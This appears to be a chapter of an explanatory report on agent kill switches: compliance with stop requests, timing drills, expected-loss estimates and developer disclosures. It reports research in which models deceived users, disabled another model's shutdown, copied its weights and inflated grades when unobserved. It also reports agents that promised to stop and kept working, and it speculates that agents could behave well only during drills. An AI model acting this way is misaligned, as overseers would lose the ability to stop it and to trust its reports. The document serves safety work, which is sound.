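An agent that never resists its own shutdown may still interfere with another agent's. In 2026, researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. Rogelberg reports that all seven acted to preserve the other model. Their methods included deceiving the user, disabling the shutdown, and copying the other model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) elsewhere.

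Some of the models had to grade the other one. According to Fortune (2026), they graded accurately when they thought people were watching and inflated the scores when they thought nobody was. Dawn Song, who led the research, said the prompt never mentioned protecting the other model. The models learned about it from documents in their working environment.

All seven models did this, but the result doesn't show how often they would do it in real work, where a company would seldom supply documents about a relationship between two models. It also doesn't show solidarity among machines. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating human behaviour in their training text, or may be generally reluctant to harm others.

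The finding matters because companies increasingly use one model to watch another. If the engineer relies on a language model to read her agent's log overnight, that model might describe a harmful deletion mildly because a frank report would get the agent shut down. Nobody would then know to use the kill switch. She can reduce the risk by asking the monitor only for specific facts, such as which files are gone, and giving it no part in the decision to stop the agent. A simple program could check some of those facts instead.

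### Whether models recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work, because it expects somebody to read the result, or worse, because it treats the shutdown as part of a game. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found signs of the second effect in Gemini's reasoning. In 89% of the runs where Gemini had been warned about a shutdown and did not go straight to it, the reasoning included speculation about whether the message was part of the real challenge.

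Chen and colleagues used 400 scenarios to test directly whether GPT-4.1 acts differently when told that a situation is real. The model took the risky action in 21.25% of them when the prompt said that its decisions had real consequences, and in 18.75% when the prompt said that everything was fictional. The difference of ten scenarios could be chance, and the model may not have treated either statement as true.

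Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. With the stop request included, the average was 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Real transcripts from a separate collection scored 0.81, so the SWE-chat developer sessions looked no more like a test than real use did. Adding the stop request raised the SWE-chat average from 0.43 to 0.79.

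These scores describe how the transcripts looked to outside judges, who also saw the model's reply, so the models under test may have noticed more or less than the judges did. If recognising a test made models much more obedient, we would expect the most non-compliance in SWE-chat, the setting least recognisable as a test. Its overall rate of non-compliance, 1.4%, lies between those of the two benchmarks. This is some reassurance, but the settings differ in too many other ways for it to settle the matter.

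### What a single reply can show

Biyani and colleagues blocked every command the models issued for the task. This made the test cheap and harmless to run, and let them put the same request to seven models at the same relative point in a job. But the test measures only a model's immediate response. It counts an agent as non-compliant if it issues one more command, even if it would have stopped at the next step, and as compliant if it agrees to stop, even if it would have resumed a minute later.

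An agent can agree to stop and then continue. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent named Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who addressed it. Ash could not halt its own process or block messages, so even a sincere promise would have had no effect. For the same reason, a reply of "stop" in ShutdownMod doesn't show that sub-agents or commands already running would end.

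The maths test covers some of what is missing, because its commands worked and a model could interfere with its own shutdown, but it used a single artificial task. A company could combine the two methods by copying one of its own jobs into a sealed environment, letting the agent work there for hours, and sending a stop at a random moment. It could then check which processes were still running ten minutes later. Each test would take much longer, so the company could run far fewer of them.

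Even that would leave out what an agent does before anyone asks it to stop. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would score as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking. They also tested only goals given in the prompt, and an agent with another goal left over from training might resist more.

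## Estimating the safety of a particular deployment

Published compliance rates and stop times were measured on other people's agents, so a company that wants to know how much harm its own kill switch would prevent has to take its own measurements. It can do most of this before the agent starts work.

### Five checks before the agent starts

The engineer begins by listing every irreversible action the agent could take. She should work from what the agent's logins allow, because the task specification covers only what she expects the agent to do. For each action, she notes the commit point, who could restore the earlier state, and whether anything delays the action. She also lists any jobs the agent can schedule, since they may run after the agent has stopped. The harness must also refuse requests for tools it doesn't recognise. In one of Khan's experiments, Llama 3.3 invented tool names in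 117 of 1,000 runs.

Next she times how long it actually takes to stop the agent. A colleague picks an hour without telling her and has the agent start deleting a dummy folder named after the company's accounts. She measures from when the first deletion appears in the log to the last deletion in the storage provider's records, because the harness's message that the agent has stopped comes too early. If the agent will run at night, she has to run some of these tests at night.

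She also needs a drill in which the agent is busy when the stop arrives. It should have a command running in the background, a bulk deletion under way at the provider, a sub-agent at work, a failed request waiting for a retry, and an approval request open. Dummy tools can write a timed entry at the point where real ones would commit, as Khan's did. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* supplies a checklist for the result:

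- No new tool call or model request starts.
- Every open approval request closes.
- Sub-agents stop and report who stopped them.
- The model later receives a true account of what happened.
- The process runs its closing routines before it exits.

The last two points were still unsolved there. When a stop closed an approval request, the harness sent the model a message that the action had been "denied, do not retry", so a resumed job would start with wrong information about what the user wanted. One stop test also failed once in ten runs, and nobody found the cause. Because failures can be intermittent, a single successful drill is weak evidence that a stop works. To show with 95% confidence that it works at least 95% of the time, the engineer would need 59 successes in a row (0.95^59 ≈ 0.05), or 299 to show that it works at least 99% of the time.

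To estimate compliance, she can insert stop requests into records of the agent's earlier work, as in ShutdownMod, using the model and message channel that she will use in practice, since both can make a large difference. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) placed an order to halt in tool output while agents were working on a task. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 trials, but five other models stopped in at most 5 of 20 each, so the six models together stopped in 28 of 120 trials (23%). When the harness looked for the order and ended the run itself, all 120 runs stopped, as the design guaranteed. Caution about orders inside tool output may partly explain the low rate, but in a related test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini acknowledged the order in all 20 trials when it arrived as an ordinary message, and still finished the task every time. Newer models probably do better,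 but a company can't assume so without testing its own.

Finally, the engineer should list who will be awake and authorized to stop the agent, with a name and a deputy for every hour of the run, and confirm that each of them can log in to everything a stop requires. Perez notes that the permissions needed for a lasting halt may belong to different parties, so that nobody can complete it alone. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to give the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. The same split would suit an agent, with anyone able to raise the alarm and one person on duty able to stop the agent without asking a manager.

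### Three worked cases

The checks provide estimates for the four terms of s, the share of harm that the kill switch prevents. The examples below use invented inputs. In all three, people decide to stop in 0.9 of the cases where they see trouble in time, the stop halts everything in 0.95 of those, and the agent doesn't work against it in 0.99 of the rest. The cases differ only in how often a stop comes in time, for which they use the earlier timing figures. For a coding agent that somebody watches constantly,

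s = 0.82 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.69

To make the cases comparable, assume also that each agent starts on a harmful course in one run out of 100 (q = 0.01) and that the harm would cost $50,000 if nobody stopped the agent. Without a kill switch, the expected loss would be $500 a run.

| Agent | Stopped in time | s | q(1 − s) | Expected loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, watched constantly | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.31% | $153 |
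| Email agent, checked every half hour | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.78% | $390 |
| Operations agent that can delete a database in seconds | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.00% | $500 |

The operations agent has the same kill switch as the coding agent and equally decisive people, but the switch saves only about 40 cents a run. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Coding agent | Email agent | Operations agent |
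|---|---|---|---|
| None | $153 | $390 | $500 |
| Every stop comes in time | $77 | $77 | $77 |
| People always decide to stop | $114 | $378 | $500 |
| Every stop halts everything | $135 | $384 | $500 |
| Perfect compliance | $149 | $389 | $500 |
| Half as many harmful starts | $76 | $195 | $250 |

With a ten-minute hold on deletions and somebody watching constantly, nearly every stop of the operations agent would come in time. This would raise s from 0.001 to about 0.85 and cut the expected loss to $77. Perfect compliance would save less than a cent. For the coding agent, halving q with a better specification would reduce the expected loss as much as perfect timing would.

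The 0.9 assumed for deciding to stop the agent may be far too high. According to a Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites, pilots break off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to break off every one. Most of these landings probably end safely, which makes it tempting to continue. Most alarms about an agent probably also turn out to be harmless, which creates the same temptation. If people stopped the coding agent as rarely as pilots break off these approaches, s would fall from 0.69 to 0.02. Reminders may help. After the death on the escalator near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. That is only one case, but reminders take little effort.

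### When compliance or shared failures matter most

Compliance ranks last in these examples because it starts at 0.99. If the coding agent's only stop were a message that the model obeyed 23% of the time, as in Munirathinam's test, s would be 0.16.

A capable agent that expects to be stopped could be a more serious problem, because it might also defeat a hard stop. If it defeated the stop 60% of the time, the coding agent's s would be 0.28 and the expected loss $360. Restoring compliance to 0.99 would then save $207 a run, compared with $180 from halving q and $31 from perfect timing. If the agent also kept half of its harmful actions out of the log, s would fall to 0.14. Drills might not reveal this, since the agent could behave well whenever it suspected a drill.

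The order of importance also changes when several things fail for the same reason. If two kill switches each fail 5% of the time, independently, both fail in 0.25% of cases. If outages of a shared login service cause all the failures, both fail 5% of the time and the second switch adds nothing. The same cause can also create the danger and disable the stop. Perez describes malware that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, which attackers had built to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. An intruder who takes over the engineer's account could likewise redirect her agent and lock her out of the stop page. A slower switch with a separate login would then be worth more than a faster one that uses hers. She can test whether a switch depends on the usual login service by running one drill with that service turned off.

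Agents can also fail together. If a company runs 20 agents with the same model and specification, they may all make the same mistake on the same night. The average loss is the same as if they failed independently, but one night in 100 costs up to $1 million instead of $50,000. One person may also have to deal with all 20 at once. The company can reduce this risk by starting one agent a day before the others and checking its work.

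### What the same effort buys

Suppose the company can spare an engineer for one day, and each of four measures would take a day to set up. The table shows what each would do for the email and operations agents, again with assumed effects.

| Measure | Assumed effect | Email agent | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $390 | $500 |
| Narrower permissions | Half of the harmful courses become impossible | $195 | $250 |
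| A hold | Lasts long enough for somebody to look and respond | $77 | $77 |
| Approval of selected actions | People refuse 80% of the harmful requests they see | $234 | $100 |
| Shorter tasks | The agent works for ten minutes, then waits for somebody to look | $232 | $494 |

The hold performs best in the estimate because it improves the weakest term, but it depends on somebody checking the agent. Somebody checks the email agent every half hour, so its hold has to last 32 minutes, which delays every message by that long. The operations agent needs a hold of only ten minutes if somebody watches it constantly. If somebody checked it only every half hour, a ten-minute hold would leave the expected loss at about $386.

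Narrower permissions come second for the email agent, and unlike the hold, they work when everybody is asleep. They also limit an agent that ignores stop messages, as long as it can't find another login. A written notice is a poor substitute for removing access. When Munirathinam had a server display a message saying that automated access was prohibited, four models withdrew in 66 of the 80 trials in which they received it, whereas a login without access would have failed in all 80.

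The approval figures assume that the operations agent asks before every deletion, and that the email agent asks only before writing to a new recipient, with those emails accounting for half of the harm. These figures are the least reliable in the table because they also assume that people refuse 80% of dangerous requests. If people refused only 13.6%, as the paid testers did in Anthropic's experiment, the operations agent's expected loss would be $432 instead of $100. Asking rarely, and only about serious actions, should help people stay alert, but nobody has shown that it raises the refusal rate to 80%.

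Shorter tasks help the email agent because it can do nothing while it waits, so how long people take to respond no longer matters. But if somebody checks every half hour, the agent would work for only ten minutes out of every thirty. The operations agent gains almost nothing, because it can delete the database at any point in those ten minutes.

Using both measures would cut the operations agent's expected loss to about $38, because narrower permissions reduce q and a hold raises s. A company that can implement only one should usually start with a hold if somebody will be watching the agent, and with narrower permissions otherwise.

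### Who should provide the stop

The company that runs an agent often buys the harness from one firm and rents computers from another, so it can't carry out all of this alone. An international meeting on AI safety, hosted by Singapore in May 2026, led to a consensus report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The report lists interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Interruptibility means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the controls that allow this.

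The report divides the work as follows:

- Agent developers build stops that operate outside the model's reasoning. They also provide milder measures, such as slowing the agent down, pausing it, isolating it, or redirecting it without ending the whole job.
- Deployers, the organisations that put the agent to work, decide how serious a problem must be before each measure applies.
- Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for reversing its effects when necessary. This may be the deployer, the cloud platform or both.

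This division makes the parties best able to repair damage responsible for repairing it. At PocketOS, for example, only Railway could restore the deleted database. But nobody can reverse an agent's actions "at any point" if it has sent an email or published customer data. The principle also sets no stop time or success rate, so the operations agent could have every mechanism on the list and still have an s of 0.001.

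### What developers disclose

A deployer needs facts from the developer to estimate s, and these are often missing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It is based on public documents and correspondence with developers, not on tests of the agents, so some agents may have a stop that isn't documented, and the documented stops may not all work.

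They found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Users of two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, couldn't easily intervene once a task had started. Twelve of the 30 agents offered either no usage monitoring or only a notice when users reached their limit.

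On some business platforms, a customer can stop an agent only by stopping all of its agents at once or withdrawing the deployment. This makes people less likely to use the stop, which is reasonable because a needless stop costs more. In the earlier false-alarm example, a needless stop cost $500, and stopping was worthwhile whenever the chance of a $50,000 harm was above about 1%. If halting every agent costs $5,000, the threshold rises to about 9%. When only one alarm in 13 is genuine, the customer should therefore let the agent run, even though stopping that agent alone would have been worthwhile.

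Developers disclosed even less about safety tests. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Staufer said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers concentrate on the safety of the underlying model and disclose little or nothing about the agent built on it. Tests of the model alone can help a deployer estimate compliance, but not determine whether a stop will halt everything.
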